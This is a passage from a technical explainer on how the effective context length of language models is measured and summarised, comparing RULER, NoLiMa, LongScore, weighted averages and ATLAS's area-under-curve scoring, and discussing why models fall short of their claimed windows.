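The four models rank in the same order by average score as by base score, so Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary averages mostly measure how good a model is on short inputs. LongScore ranks Llama3.1-8B first and Llama3.2-1B second, ahead of Qwen2.5-14B, even though the 1B model's average score is only half of Qwen2.5-14B's.

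Applying LongScore to RULER's published results, with the 4K score as the base, also changes the models' order. Yi-34B overtakes Llama3.1-70B, and LWM-7B overtakes Phi3-medium. In both cases a single length makes the difference. Phi3-medium loses a smaller share of its 4K score than LWM-7B at 8K, 16K, 32K and 64K, but at 128K it loses 50.5%, compared with 21.0% for LWM-7B.

To check that LongScore works, Yang and colleagues compared three pairs of models for which they were fairly sure of the right order, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. LongScore gave the expected order each time, with a wider gap than the plain average. This is only weak evidence, because the models in each pair had similar base scores (59.5% and 59.6% for the Gemini models) and the plain average ranked them the same way. The pairs don't test the most important cases, where the two measures disagree.

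Yang and colleagues acknowledge that LongScore can fluctuate a lot when the base is low. In one of their own results, a Llama model with a base of 19.2% scored 16.5% at 8K and 17.7% at 16K. That rise of about one point moved its LongScore from −14% to −8%.

### Strong and weak models under each bar

The table below applies the three rules from the LWM example to seven models in RULER's results. As before, the 4K score stands in for a short-input baseline.

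| Model | 4K score (%) | Fixed bar of 85.6% | Fixed bar of 75% | 85% of its own 4K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 94.7 | 64K | >128K | >128K |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 64K | >128K | 64K |
| Llama3.1-70B | 96.5 | 64K | 64K | 64K |
| GradientAI's Llama3-70B | 95.1 | 16K | 64K | 64K |
| Mistral-v0.2 (7B) | 93.6 | 16K | 32K | 16K |
| LWM-7B | 82.3 | <4K | 8K | 16K |
| LongAlpaca-13B | 60.6 | <4K | <4K | 16K |

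A relative threshold can make a weak model look as good as a much stronger one. LongAlpaca answers 60.6% of questions correctly at 4K, so it only has to stay above 51.5%, and it passes at 16K with 56.6%. Mistral-v0.2 has the same relative effective length but scores 87.2% at 16K, so it is much more useful to anyone who wants correct answers from a document of that length.

*NoLiMa* reports a similar reversal among much stronger models. Llama 3.3 70B scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every length in the table, from 1K to 32K. Yet Claude's effective length is 4K and Llama's is 2K, because Llama's better results on short inputs give it a higher threshold. At 4K, Llama's 81.5% falls below its threshold, while Claude's 77.6% is enough to meet its lower one. With a fixed threshold of 80%, Llama's effective length would be 4K and Claude's 2K.

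A relative bar is still better for judging whether extending a model's window worked, because a fixed bar also reflects how good the original model was. For example, GradientAI's model has an effective length of only 16K on RULER, but its score at 64K is just 15% lower than its score at 4K. A relative bar also makes it easier to compare tests of different difficulty, since each test has its own reference point.

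A relative bar can't fix a test that is too hard to begin with. Modarressi and colleagues mention BABILong, a benchmark with a counting task on which accuracy is 28% even without irrelevant text. A model with that base score would pass *NoLiMa*'s rule by answering 24% of the questions correctly. *NoLiMa* therefore uses needles that models can handle easily on short inputs. A relative bar is most informative when every model starts near 100%, but a fixed bar then gives similar results. For GPT-4o in *NoLiMa*, 85% of the base score is 84.4%, just over a point below RULER's fixed bar.

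A tester can also set both an absolute and a relative threshold. If a model must score at least 75% and keep 85% of its 4K score, LongAlpaca fails at 4K, LWM reaches 8K and GradientAI's model reaches 64K. A relative length is hard to interpret without the base score, because readers can't tell whether the model kept a good score or a bad one.

### Effective lengths without a stated bar

Many uses of the term are looser. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), a paper on how AI agents shorten their working history, defines the effective context window as the cut-off where a model's reasoning degrades in a way that is "no longer desirable". That may be enough for a paper about something else, but two people applying this definition to the same performance curve could arrive at very different lengths.

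Paulsen (2025), in *Context Is What You Need*, set out to measure a "maximum effective context window" directly. Paulsen generated 10,000 facts such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons" and gave 11 models a growing number of them, in random order. There were four kinds of question:

- how many objects one person has
- how many objects of a given type or colour there are
- how many objects there are in total
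- the numbers for everyone with a given type or colour, sorted by the owners' names and joined into one string

Accuracy declined sharply on all four. Paulsen reports that most models had severely degraded by 1,000 tokens and that a few failed with as few as 100. GPT-5 made no errors below 500 tokens. Models with windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens were thus failing on a page or two of simple sentences.

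But it is unclear how much of this decline comes from length. Paulsen wanted to show that token length, not the number of steps, causes the breakdown, but when a model has to add up every number in the list, the two grow together. Each sentence is roughly ten tokens long, so 1,000 tokens contain about 100 numbers to add. Models did better when they had to pick out one colour first and add up only those numbers. Paulsen takes this as further evidence that long contexts hurt performance, since the filtered list is shorter, but it could equally be because there is less to add. Tests that hold the question fixed and add irrelevant text, as *NoLiMa* does, avoid this problem.

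The paper also defines the maximum effective context window inconsistently. In the introduction, it is the point beyond which more tokens no longer meaningfully improve the output. In the appendix, it is the largest input before performance begins to degrade measurably. Elsewhere, Paulsen emphasises the point up to which accuracy is near perfect. The choice of definition changes the result for LWM on RULER. LWM's scores are never near perfect, so its length by the third definition would be below 4K. By the second, it is between 4K and 8K, where its scores first measurably decline. The first can't be determined from the curve, which doesn't show where extra text stops helping.

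Paulsen gives no numerical threshold and no table of the resulting lengths. The paper relies on p-values, which indicate how likely a pattern is to arise by chance. These are extremely small, which establishes that accuracy and length are related, but not where a model stops being usable. Defining effective length by measurable decline is also a problem because the result depends on sample size. With more data, a tester can detect smaller declines, so the effective length shrinks even if the model stays the same.

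Finally, the tested range is short. The three harder tasks reached only about 2,000 to 3,600 tokens, and the one-person question went up to about 90,000 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model tested furthest. The results are a useful warning about tasks that need every item in a list, but they don't provide a length that can be compared with one from RULER or *NoLiMa*.

### Where more text stops helping

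Researchers used the term "effective context" in another sense before long windows existed. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) examined how much of the preceding text LSTM language models use to predict the next word. LSTMs read text one token at a time and were a standard design before transformers.

"Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away" compared the predictions a trained model made from only the most recent *n* tokens with those it made from all the preceding text. It measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next word. The model's perplexity on a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles was roughly 59, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 59 equally likely words. The paper defined the effective context size as the number of tokens at which perplexity comes within 1% to 2% of its value with unlimited context.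 This was about 150 tokens for the newspaper articles and 250 for Wikipedia articles. Changing the model's size and other settings changed its perplexity but had little effect on the effective context size.

This bar is also relative to the model's own performance, but it measures something different from RULER or *NoLiMa*. Text beyond the effective context size doesn't help on average, while text beyond an effective length in RULER's sense comes with wrong answers, so a model can have a small value for one and a large value for the other. Perplexity averages over every word in a text, and most words depend mainly on what came just before them. The answer to a needle question depends entirely on one sentence that may be a hundred thousand tokens back.

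The average also hides large differences between words. For common words, the LSTM gained almost nothing from text more than 50 tokens back, and for words such as "the" it relied on the last ten tokens. For rare words, it needed more than 200 tokens.

Even within the effective context size, the model used the topic of distant text but not its word order. Khandelwal and colleagues found that shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back barely changed the model's predictions, while replacing those words with unrelated text made its predictions worse. An effective context size of 200 tokens therefore does not mean that the model could have answered a question about a sentence 150 tokens back.

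## How can one number summarise the whole decline?

An effective length marks only one point on a score–length curve, so it can hide large differences between models. For example, GPT-4 and Llama3.1-70B both have an effective length of 64K on RULER, but GPT-4 scores almost 15 points higher at 128K.

A weighted average uses every measured score. The tester gives each tested length a weight, multiplies each score by the weight for its length, adds up the results and divides by the total weight:

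> weighted average score = (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*S*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

*S*₁ is the score at the shortest tested length, *w*₁ is its weight, and so on up to the longest. Equal weights give the ordinary average, which is 91.6% for GPT-4 and 89.6% for Llama3.1-70B. Equal weighting is also a choice, because it treats a failure at 128K as no more or less important than one at 4K.

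### RULER's rising and falling weights

Hsieh and colleagues publish two weighted averages for every model alongside its effective length. In one, the weights rise from 1 at 4K to 6 at 128K, to represent someone who mostly sends long inputs. In the other, they fall from 6 to 1, for someone who mostly sends short ones. Both sets of weights add up to 21. For GPT-4 the sums are:

- rising: (1 × 96.6 + 2 × 96.3 + 3 × 95.2 + 4 × 93.2 + 5 × 87.0 + 6 × 81.2) / 21 = 89.0
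- falling: (6 × 96.6 + 5 × 96.3 + 4 × 95.2 + 3 × 93.2 + 2 × 87.0 + 1 × 81.2) / 21 = 94.1

Llama3.1-70B scores 85.5 with rising weights, for the user with long inputs, and 93.7 with falling weights, for the user with short ones. GPT-4 leads it by about three and a half points in the first case and by less than half a point in the second.

GPT-4's lead over Llama3.1-70B comes almost entirely from the 128K score. Llama3.1-70B scores slightly higher at 16K, 32K and 64K. If the 128K score made up less than about 3% of the total weight, and the other five lengths shared the rest equally, Llama3.1-70B would rank higher.

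Hsieh and colleagues rank their 17 models by both averages. Gemini-1.5-Pro and GPT-4 come first and second either way, but some of the others change rank considerably. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which scores only 53.7% at 128K, is fourth with falling weights and ninth with rising ones. GLM4-9B is sixth with falling weights and third with rising ones, which puts it ahead of Llama3.1-70B even though it scores lower than that model at every length up to 64K. LWM-7B, which never reaches RULER's threshold, scores 14 points above Mistral-v0.2 with rising weights and more than five points below it with falling weights.

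When two models' curves cross, which one has the higher weighted average depends on how much weight each length gets. Yang and colleagues give an example from a task where the model must report, in order, several numbers scattered through a long text. Qwen2.5-7B has the higher average across all lengths, but Llama3.1-8B does better at 128K and 255K. Unlike LongScore, a weighted average also rises with ability on short inputs.

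RULER's weights favour long inputs less than they might seem to. They follow a length's position in the list, and each length is double the one before, so the weight grows with the logarithm of the length: *w* = 1 + log₂(*L* / 4K). An input of 128K tokens is 32 times as long as one of 4K but counts only six times as much. If the weights were proportional to length (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32), GPT-4 would get 85.8 and Llama3.1-70B would get 78.9, a gap of seven points, because the 128K score would make up about half of the average.

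Weights based on position also depend on which lengths the tester includes. If RULER added a test at 96K, the two heaviest weights would both fall above 64K, and a model that is weak at those lengths would score lower even though it hadn't changed.

### The area under the curve

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, a benchmark that tests models at eight lengths from 8K to 1M, avoid this problem by averaging over the curve itself. They plot the score against the number of tokens, join neighbouring points with straight lines, measure the area underneath and divide by the width of the plot. Each piece between two neighbouring lengths is a trapezoid, so its area is its width times the average of the two scores:

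> AUC = sum of [(*L*ᵢ₊₁ − *L*ᵢ) × (*S*ᵢ + *S*ᵢ₊₁) / 2] / (longest length − shortest length)

An extra test at 96K would split the range from 64K to 128K in two, but the two parts together would still count for the same share of the total.

For GPT-4's RULER scores, the areas of the five trapezoids, with widths in thousands of tokens, are 4 × 96.45, 8 × 95.75, 16 × 94.2, 32 × 90.1 and 64 × 84.1. They add up to 10,924.6. Dividing by the total width of 124 gives 88.1. The same calculation for Llama3.1-70B gives 85.2.

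The AUC is a weighted average of the measured scores. Each score's weight is proportional to the distance between the context lengths on either side of it or, for the first and last scores, the distance to the only neighbouring length. On RULER's grid, this gives 38.7% of the weight to 64K and 25.8% to 128K. Llama3.1-70B, whose score drops sharply at 128K, therefore gets a higher average than it would with weights proportional to the number of tokens.

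The result also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If every doubling has the same width, so that 4K to 8K is as wide as 64K to 128K, the AUC is 92.1 for GPT-4 and 91.2 for Llama3.1-70B. This table compares the six ways of averaging the same two curves.

| Weighting | Weight on 64K | Weight on 128K | GPT-4 | Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, 6 to 1 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 94.1 | 93.7 |
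| AUC, equal width for each doubling | 20.0% | 10.0% | 92.1 | 91.2 |
| Equal | 16.7% | 16.7% | 91.6 | 89.6 |
| Rising, 1 to 6 | 23.8% | 28.6% | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| AUC, width in tokens (ATLAS's rule) | 38.7% | 25.8% | 88.1 | 85.2 |
| Proportional to tokens | 25.4% | 50.8% | 85.8 | 78.9 |

GPT-4 is ahead in every row, but its lead ranges from 0.4 to 6.9 points. A published average therefore means little without its weights.

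ATLAS's own grid runs up to 1M tokens, which makes the emphasis on long inputs much stronger. The weights of its eight lengths are:

| 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 9.4% | 18.9% | 37.8% | 25.2% |

The scores at 512K and 1M together carry 63% of the weight. A model that scored zero at the four shortest lengths and 100% at the others would still have an AUC of about 91. Huang and colleagues want long inputs to dominate, and they point out that the doubling grid achieves this without tuning. But the trapezoid rule assumes a straight line between neighbouring points, and half of the range lies between 512K and 1M, where they test no lengths. The AUC will be too low for a model that holds up until 900K and then collapses, and too high for one that collapses just after 512K.

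### From curves to an ATLAS score

ATLAS's headline number, ATLAScore, combines several curves. Huang and colleagues compute an AUC for each of seven abilities, such as retrieval, reasoning and understanding code. They average the three basic abilities into one category score and the four closer to practical use into another. The third category consists of two existing sets of questions, which they leave at their original lengths because stretching or shrinking the texts would distort the tasks. ATLAScore is the harmonic mean of the three category scores:

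> ATLAScore = 3 / (1/*B* + 1/*C* + 1/*S*)

*B* is the score for basic abilities, *C* the score for applications and *S* the score for the questions at their original lengths. A harmonic mean falls well below the ordinary average when one of the scores is low. With category scores of 90, 90 and 30, the ordinary average is 70 and the harmonic mean is 54. (Huang and colleagues give 50.6 for this example, which seems to be a slip.)

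They report ATLAScore twice, once with the curves cut off at 128K and once with the full range up to 1M.

### How much the weights change the ranking

Huang and colleagues checked whether a different weighting would have changed their ranking of 26 models. They computed two more versions of the AUC, multiplying each interval by an extra factor. One factor rises from 1 at 8K to 8 at 1M, and the other falls from 8 to 1. These are RULER's rising and falling weights extended to eight lengths, but applied in addition to the interval widths.

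All three versions ranked the models in the same order up to 128K. Up to 1M, no model moved by more than one place, and the Spearman rank correlation with the standard version was at least 0.997, where 1 means identical rankings.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues describe the falling version as a stand-in for how often people use each length, but the widths of the intervals largely cancel the falling factor, so 512K and 1M together still carry a little over 40% of the weight, while 8K, 16K and 32K together carry about 10%. None of the three versions represents a user who mostly sends short inputs. The category at original lengths, which makes up a third of the formula, is also the same in all three.

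Scores up to 1M also range so widely, from 15.8 to 70.5, that a shift of a few points rarely changes the models' order. The scores did change with the falling factor; GPT-5.2's, for instance, rose from 58.2 to 62.6.

Raising the ceiling from 128K to 1M had a larger effect. It changed the rank of 20 of the 26 models and moved seven of those by two or more places. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leads up to 128K, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 leads up to 1M. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drops from fourth to eighth as its score falls from 73.7 to 58.2, while Gemini 3 Flash rises from seventh to fifth.

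The rank correlation between the two rankings is still 0.976, even though a leading model drops four places. So with a correlation of 0.997, the weights could still change the result of a particular comparison.

Raising the upper limit of the AUC also changes how much each range of lengths counts. The range from 8K to 128K makes up all of the shorter AUC but only 11.8% of the longer one (120K of 1,016K tokens), so the two published AUCs are enough to work out a model's average between 128K and 1M. On the basic abilities, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 score almost the same up to 128K, at 88.0 and 89.0. Over the full range they score 58.7 and 77.2, which implies averages of about 55 and 76 beyond 128K. These two averages describe the difference between the models better than a ranking by either AUC.

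Long tests are also expensive. A full ATLAS run takes about 1.7 billion input tokens per model, and the 1M length alone accounts for roughly 45% of them. Huang and colleagues found that testing only at 128K costs 14.5% as much and gives a ranking that correlates at 0.977 with the full one. They recommend it only for a first screening, because it can't detect a model whose performance collapses at 256K.

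### Lengths that a model does not support

An average over a fixed grid needs a score at every length, including those beyond a model's window. RULER uses whatever the model scored there, which is often zero. DBRX, a Databricks model with a claimed length of 32K, scores 95.1%, 93.8%, 83.6% and 63.1% at the four lengths up to 32K, then 2.4% at 64K and zero at 128K. Its rising average is 38.0 because the last two lengths carry more than half of the weight.

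Leaving out the lengths a model doesn't support would favour models with small windows, because their averages would cover only the shorter lengths. With weights of 1 to 4 kept for the remaining lengths, DBRX's average would increase to 78.6, ahead of Phi3-medium's rising average of 74.8 over all six. But Phi3-medium scores much higher than DBRX at 32K, 86.8% against 63.1%, and loses most of its points at lengths DBRX doesn't accept.

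The right treatment depends on what the average is for. Someone choosing a model for documents that include some of 64K tokens should count the failures, because a model that can't accept those documents is no use for them. Someone studying how well models read the inputs they accept should compare the models only over lengths that all of them support.

When an input is too long for a model's window, ATLAS cuts text from the middle until it fits. Huang and colleagues argue that the score then reflects what the model can do within its limit. Elsewhere they acknowledge that results beyond 128K mix real weakness on long inputs with inputs that didn't fit. They give the example of GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model whose score drops from 30.1 at 128K to 7.0 at 256K.

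GPT-5.2 has a 400K-token window, so the whole input didn't fit at 512K or 1M, the two lengths that carry 63% of the weight. Its fall from fourth place to eighth is probably due partly to the size of its window and partly to poor reading within it, but the ranking doesn't show how much each contributed.

Cutting the middle of the input can also make a model look better than it is. In ATLAS's in-context learning task, the model gets a long series of labelled examples and has to label a new one. GPT-5.2's AUC up to 1M on this task is 98.0, but its score at "1M" comes from a much shorter input. Presumably a few hundred thousand tokens of examples were enough for the task.

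Some tasks are missing the short lengths. ATLAS's code task starts at 32K because a whole software project can't sensibly shrink to 8K or 16K. This matters little for a summary that covers lengths up to 1M, where those two lengths carry only 1.6% of the weight, but they carry 13% in a summary up to 128K.

### Benchmarks with uneven lengths

Many benchmarks don't have a grid. Their questions come with texts of whatever length the original documents had, and the score is the plain average over all the questions. This is also a weighted average over lengths, where each length's weight is its share of the questions. Nobody chose those weights, and most reports don't mention them.

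Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions: 70 with texts under 4K tokens, 20 between 4K and 8K, and 10 between 8K and 16K. A model that answers 90%, 70% and 40% of these groups correctly scores 81% overall. If its accuracy on the longest texts rose from 40% to 60%, the overall score would rise by only two points. With equal weights for the three groups, it would rise by almost seven.

Yang and colleagues found this effect in LongBench, an early and widely used collection of tasks on long texts. They tested five methods of extending a model's context and broke the results down by text length. On a task called Multi-News, texts under 4K tokens were the largest group, and every method's average was close to its score on those texts alone. Most of LongBench's texts are no longer than about 8K tokens, so a good average on it is weak evidence of how well a model handles 100K.

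Uneven lengths cause another problem for methods that compress the input to a fixed size. A method that compresses inputs to 4K tokens leaves shorter texts unchanged. Yang and colleagues point out that the average then mixes compressed and uncompressed results in unknown proportions, so a method can seem to barely hurt performance because it left many inputs unchanged. Their benchmark has the same number of examples at each length.

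ATLAS has a milder version of the problem in its third category. One of that category's two question sets is LongBench-v2, a successor to LongBench with 503 questions on texts from 8K to 2M words. Each question counts equally, however long its text. Both ATLAScores use the same score for this category, so the one labelled "8K–128K" includes some questions on texts far longer than 128K tokens.

### Weights that match real use

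Hsieh and colleagues say that the weights should ideally reflect the lengths of the inputs people send. They had no such data, so they used rising and falling weights to represent two imagined users. Data on real inputs has since become available, and the lengths vary widely between kinds of use.

Most chat messages are short. *Denoising Surface* (2026), a paper on the cost of running language models, reports that prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots, have a median length of 42 tokens and a mean of 99.8. RULER's shortest input is about a hundred times as long as the median prompt. For someone who sends only messages like these, all the weight should go on RULER's 4K score, where GPT-4 and Llama3.1-70B differ by a tenth of a point.

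Requests from software are longer. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests made between April 2025 and April 2026 to a platform that hosts models for other companies and developers. The totals give an average of about 5,800 input tokens per request. Most inputs had between 100 and 100,000 tokens, and the median was in the thousands every month.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) analysed traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. A blog post about the study, *ai traffic is becoming workflow traffic*, reports that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and that programming requests often exceeded 20,000.

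Any set of weights implies an average input length, which can be compared with these figures. RULER's falling weights are meant for short inputs, but the average they imply, about 23K tokens, is still too long for ordinary requests. It is four times the average on Nixon and colleagues' platform. RULER's rising weights imply an average of 61K. ATLAS's AUC up to 1M weights every length from 8K to 1M equally, which implies an average of 516K.

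Coding agents are the main exception. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 357,161 model calls that 43 developers made through Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent resends its whole working history with every call, so its inputs are long even when the developer has typed only a sentence. Inputs averaged about 203K tokens for Claude Code and 122K for Codex. The paper counts the calls in bands of input length, each twice as wide as the last, and these counts can be used directly as weights. The last column shows each band's weight in ATLAS's AUC up to 1M.

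| Length of the stored history | Claude Code calls | Codex calls | Share of ATLAS's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8K | 2.5% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 8K–16K | 2.9% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 16K–32K | 7.3% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 32K–64K | 14.9% | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| 64K–128K | 23.9% | 33.7% | 6.3% |
| 128K–256K | 24.8% | 42.2% | 12.6% |
| Over 256K | 23.7% | 0.0% | 75.6% |

The bands leave out the new text in each call. That text is usually short, but calls with almost no stored history often resend tens of thousands of tokens, so the first row includes some inputs that were much longer than their band.

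ATLAS gives three quarters of its weight to lengths above 256K. Fewer than a quarter of the Claude Code calls had a history that long, and only six of the 216,823 Codex calls did. For these developers, a ranking that covers lengths up to 1M overstates the importance of the longest inputs, while one that stops at 128K leaves out nearly half of their calls.

The same counts can weight the two RULER curves. If each call gets the score of the tested length at the top of its band, GPT-4 averages 85.4 and Llama3.1-70B averages 78.0. These averages are very close to those with weights proportional to tokens, but they cover only 55% of the calls, because the other 45% had histories longer than RULER's maximum of 128K.

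Weights taken from usage also have problems. Zhu and colleagues recorded their own research group's daily work, which may differ from other people's. The input lengths also depend partly on the product. Codex's inputs, for example, level off at around 231K tokens because it has a shorter window and summarises its history as it nears the limit. Some users may also keep their inputs short because models fail on long ones, in which case weights based on their habits would understate how much those failures matter.

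Prompt lengths also change quickly, and the average on OpenRouter has grown fourfold. A tester who uses such weights needs to state the source and date of the data, and to publish the score at every length so that readers with different inputs can apply their own weights.

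## Why do models fall short of their claimed windows?

Controlled experiments show that scores fall when the input contains distractors, when the question uses different words from the passage that answers it, and when irrelevant text makes the input longer. Researchers are less sure why. The leading explanation is that models get too little practice in training with long distances between related pieces of text, but the most direct evidence for this comes from two small models. The tendency to overlook the middle of the input, another well-known cause, has largely faded in newer models.

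### Rare distances in training

A transformer processes each token by comparing it with the tokens before it. This comparison, called attention, gives each earlier token a score, and the model draws most of its information from the tokens with the highest scores. Rotary position embedding makes the score depend on the distance between the two tokens, so a name 10 tokens back and the same name 10,000 tokens back get different scores. The model has to learn from its training texts how to use each distance.

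An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, argue that training texts contain too few examples of long distances. In a text of *L* tokens, the number of pairs that are *i* tokens apart is:

> *f*(*i*) = *L* − *i*

A text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair that is 2,047 tokens apart. Even if every training text filled a 2,048-token window, only a quarter of all pairs would be at least 1,024 tokens apart, and about 6% would be at least 1,536 apart. Many real texts are much shorter than the window, which makes distant pairs even rarer. In SlimPajama, a widely used collection of training text, these shares were below 20% and below 5%.

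To find out whether this affects effective length, An and colleagues trained two models from scratch on SlimPajama. Each had 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. One read the text in pieces of up to 2K tokens and the other in pieces of up to 4K. Both read a trillion tokens in total, and the researchers measured their effective length after every 10 billion. The test hid four six-digit numbers in a text, and a model passed if it found at least two. The researchers lengthened the text by 128 tokens at each step, running 500 tests per step, until the model failed.

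The model with the 4K window reached an effective length of 1.4K after training on 400 billion tokens, while the one with the 2K window needed about a trillion. They improved at the same pace up to an effective length of about 1K, and then the 2K model slowed down. The formula predicts such a gap because a stretch of 4,096 tokens contains 2,816 pairs that are 1,280 tokens apart if the model reads it in one piece, but only 1,536 if it reads two pieces of 2,048.

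An and colleagues plotted two models' effective length against the number of times that distance had occurred in each model's training, and the curves lined up. By the time either model had an effective length of 1,280 tokens, its training had included about 100 billion pairs of tokens that far apart. This is good evidence that how often a distance occurs in training matters more than the size of the training window itself. But it comes from only two runs with small models, and the researchers could change how often each distance occurred only indirectly, through the window and the amount of text.

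Evidence from larger models is consistent with this explanation but less direct. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 128K window, got much worse at finding numbers placed more than about 90K tokens before the question. An and colleagues also tested 13 open models and found that most failures occurred when the hidden numbers were in the first third of the text, farthest from the question at the end.

### Making distant text look closer

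If long distances are the problem, a model should do better when distant text appears closer. An and colleagues tested this with STRING, a method that changes the distances used in the attention formula but not the model's parameters. In a window of nine tokens, the distances from the last token back to each token, including itself, are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING changes them to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, so the three longest distances, which are the rarest in training, no longer occur.

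This relabelling would make some distant tokens look as close as the nearest ones. STRING therefore adds a small constant, 128 in the main experiments, to every distance it has changed, so that the nearest tokens keep the smallest distances. The relabelling subtracts a third of the window from each distance it changes, so in a 128K window, a token 100K back counts as being about 57K back.

On the test with four hidden numbers, STRING raised the average score of seven models from 67.8% to 85.7%. The table shows its effect on RULER scores at 128K, in percent.

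| Model | Retrieval | Variable tracking | Aggregation | Question answering | Mean of 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-70B | 78.9 | 59.2 | 39.8 | 47.6 | 66.6 |
| with STRING | 92.7 | 95.6 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 48.0 | 79.0 | 70.3 | 47.2 | 53.7 |
| with STRING | 91.2 | 98.4 | 83.7 | 52.2 | 84.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 92.6 | 70.4 | 36.2 | 58.8 | 77.0 |
| with STRING | 94.0 | 88.1 | 37.6 | 62.7 | 80.0 |

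The two large models gained 15 and 31 points without further training, so they already had much of the ability they needed at 128K. With STRING, Llama3.1-70B also scores slightly higher than Llama3.1-8B. The larger model's surprisingly low RULER score may therefore have been mostly due to difficulty with long distances between tokens.

With STRING, both large models score above the 85.6% threshold at 100K (87.2% and 87.8%), so An and colleagues report 100K as the models' effective length. However, 100K is not one of RULER's standard test lengths, and both models still score below the threshold at 128K. Llama3.1-70B also gained almost 12 points on InfiniteBench, another set of long tasks, but about 70% of that gain came from one task, looking up a value by its key, where its score rose from 2% to 76%.

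*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) tested STRING on four other open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. STRING raised the average score on *NoLiMa* and four RULER tasks, over input lengths of up to 64K tokens, by between 1.6 and 4 points for three of the models and lowered it by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B-1M. That model has a million-token window, so 64K inputs are much shorter than the distances that training would have neglected most. Small gains in this test are therefore compatible with the explanation from training, but they also show that STRING is not a general solution.

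Zhang and colleagues suggest a different reason why distance hurts, the position formula itself. Rotary position embedding works like a clock with many hands that turn at different speeds. A second hand can time events a few seconds apart, but after an hour it has gone round 60 times and you can tell almost nothing from its position about how much time has passed. In a typical configuration with 64 hands, about 53 give a consistent signal at a distance of 100 tokens, but only about 30 do at 32K. Distant text therefore has fewer usable signals, however much the model has trained.

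Zhang and colleagues' method estimates which sentences matter for the question, then shrinks the apparent distances across the rest, which brings the relevant sentences closer. It raised the five-task average by 2.4 to 8.9 points over the unmodified models. But the method also blurs the order of the irrelevant text, which could help by itself, so the gains don't confirm that the formula causes the problem. Zhang and colleagues say only that part of the problem "may stem" from the formula.

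Either explanation could account for STRING's gains, because STRING also makes distant text look closer. A rough calculation with Zhang and colleagues' formula suggests that, for text in the first third of a 128K window, where most failures occurred, STRING would restore only two or three of the 64 hands in their example. That change seems too small to produce gains of 15 to 31 points, so lack of practice is probably the more important cause in the models An and colleagues tested.

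### Training on longer sequences

Developers can give a model more practice with long distances by training it on longer sequences. Hsieh and colleagues tested this on several 7-billion-parameter versions of LWM trained on sequences up to different lengths. The versions trained on longer sequences generally scored better on RULER. Each version's score fell by a roughly constant amount every time the input length doubled, up to the longest length it had trained on. Beyond that length the score dropped abruptly, as when the version trained on 128K tokens received inputs of 256K.

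Training on longer inputs did not always help. On inputs of 256K, the version trained on 1M tokens did worse than the one trained on 512K. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to too little training after a change to a setting in the position formula, but they didn't test that. In their main results, Qwen2-72B, which trained on 32K and relies on the formula to handle longer inputs, scored far higher than LWM at every length up to 64K, though the two models differ in size and many other ways. Size seems to matter too. Among three Yi models with the same training length and mix of data, the one with 34 billion parameters scored much higher than the one with 6 billion and lost a smaller share of its score on long inputs.

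Training with a longer window can also worsen performance on short inputs. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of books. Every book was at least 65,536 tokens long, so a longer window always exposed the model to more of the same book. For each size they tried seven windows, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, with the same text, number of training steps and starting parameters.

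The researchers then tested the models on ordinary short tasks. Scores on language understanding and multiple-choice general knowledge questions rose until the training window reached about 2K tokens, then declined. Next-word prediction was best at a window of about 8K. All four sizes showed the same pattern. When they kept the sequences long but removed the long-range context, both the gain and the decline disappeared, so the information in the distant text must cause both.

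Uzunoglu and colleagues think that a model with a lot of useful text in its context can make good predictions from that text and has less need to store the knowledge in its parameters. In a second experiment that supports this, they trained existing Qwen3 models further on exam questions in fields such as law and health, attaching eight documents to each question and varying how many came from the right field. Training with more relevant documents made the models better at questions with helpful documents attached, but worse at questions with no documents or misleading ones.

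These experiments are relevant to effective length because every score–length curve starts at the score on short inputs. However, they don't measure how well a model uses long inputs, and the models in the first one were tiny by current standards. A developer who lengthens the training window may get a flatter curve that starts lower, which could even shorten the effective length under a fixed threshold such as RULER's. Something similar happens in released models. Uzunoglu and colleagues report that the 128K version of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the 65K version of OLMo 3 score lower on short tasks than the 4K and 8K versions, respectively, even though the longer-window versions had more training.

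### Distractors and loose matches

Hsieh and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers of one model, Yi-34B, on harder versions of the RULER tasks. They used inputs of up to 256K tokens, which is longer than the 200K window that the model's developer claims. Several kinds of error became more common as the inputs grew:

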